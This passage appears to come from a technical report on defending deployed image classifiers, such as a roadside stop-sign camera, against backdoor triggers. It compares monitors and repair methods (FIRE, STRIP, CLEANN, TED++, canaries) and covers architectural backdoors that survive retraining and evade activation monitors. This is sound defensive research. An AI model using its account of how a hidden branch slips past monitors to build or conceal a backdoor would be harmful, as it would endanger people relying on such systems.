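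ShrinkPad, a much simpler method than FIRE, shrinks the image slightly and fills in the border, which takes 3 to 5 ms. It beat FIRE on the first flagged image in 17 of the 21 settings, but by the tenth image FIRE was ahead in 19. The first image may be the only one that matters to a passing car, so FIRE is better suited to a fixed camera that films the same sticker all day.

False alarms are a bigger problem. On everyday photographs, average accuracy on the tenth triggered image fell only from 72.8% to 68.5% when 20% of the flagged images were clean. In deployment, though, almost all flagged images could be clean. The estimated shift would then have little to do with a trigger. Because FIRE looks for a change of label, it could turn many correct labels into wrong ones.

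FIRE also has to replace values halfway through the network, so engineers would need to split a model compiled for an NPU into parts. If the network's stages take equal time, FIRE needs about three and a half extra passes in the worst case, or 70 ms on the roadside camera.

### Test inputs at intervals

An owner can also send test images to the device while it is in use. The fingerprint queries described earlier show whether a model has changed, and *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) describes using such sensitive inputs to look for Trojans. Another kind of test input, a canary, imitates a likely trigger.

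To test the camera, the owner could paste stickers of ten colours, in ten positions and five sizes, onto five photographs of stop signs. Testing the resulting 2,500 images would take 50 seconds. If yellow stickers changed the label to "speed limit" and other colours didn't, the owner would have strong evidence of a backdoor and would know what to look for on the road. The test would miss a trigger such as a mug, so the owner should keep trying new images.

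### Backdoors in the network's structure

An attacker can also add a hidden branch to the network that takes over the output when a trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment in which such a backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after the defenders reset all the weights and retrained the network, while the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 2%.

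Childress and colleagues recommend entropy tests like STRIP with canaries, but only as one layer of defence. Both can miss a trigger that has several parts or is spread out, and an entropy test can fail if the wrong output looks plausible. Adding noise to inputs can disable a trigger that must match exactly, but stronger backdoors survive it. None of these checks removes the branch. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports a small test in which STRIP flagged none of 20 triggered images.

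Which layer an activation monitor checks could also matter. If the branch bypasses the main network, a stop sign with a trigger may produce normal stop-sign values in the second-to-last layer, and CLEANN's second stage would detect nothing unusual. This case still needs testing, but TED++ should have a better chance of catching the attack because it compares those values with the final label, and values typical of a stop sign don't fit "speed limit".

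### Monitors and explanations compared

Most of these monitors can flag an image as suspicious but can't identify which object in it an operator should remove. A class activation map of the flagged frame could narrow that down, adding 20 ms on the roadside camera. The table compares the monitors with three explanation-based methods. Memory figures are estimates for 32 by 32 images, except the one for the class activation map, which is for a small MobileNet.

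| Method | Access needed | Extra passes per image | Extra memory | Triggers missed | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities | 10 to 100 | 31 KB for ten clean images | Class-specific triggers, warping | Something in the image controls the label |
| CLEANN | Input and late internal values, which it also replaces | None, but slow extra steps | At least 335 KB | Class-specific triggers untested | Which squares look abnormal, or that late values do |
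| TED++ | Values from many layers | None | About 26 MB | Some of every type, but fewest on average | The label doesn't fit the image's path through the network |
| FIRE | Internal values, which it also replaces | Up to about 3.5 | About 2 MB | Doesn't detect triggers | A repaired label, sometimes wrong |
| Canaries | Top label | None; one for each test image | The test images | Any that the owner doesn't guess | A trigger that works |
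| Class activation map | Last grids and weights | None | About 28 KB | Triggers spread over the image | Roughly where to look, with no alarm |
| SentiNet | Gradients and class probabilities | 200 or more | 300 KB for 100 clean images, plus the backward pass | Large or class-specific triggers | Which region controls the label |
| DetectViT | Attention weights | None | Very little | Natural features such as rain | The attention pattern is abnormal |
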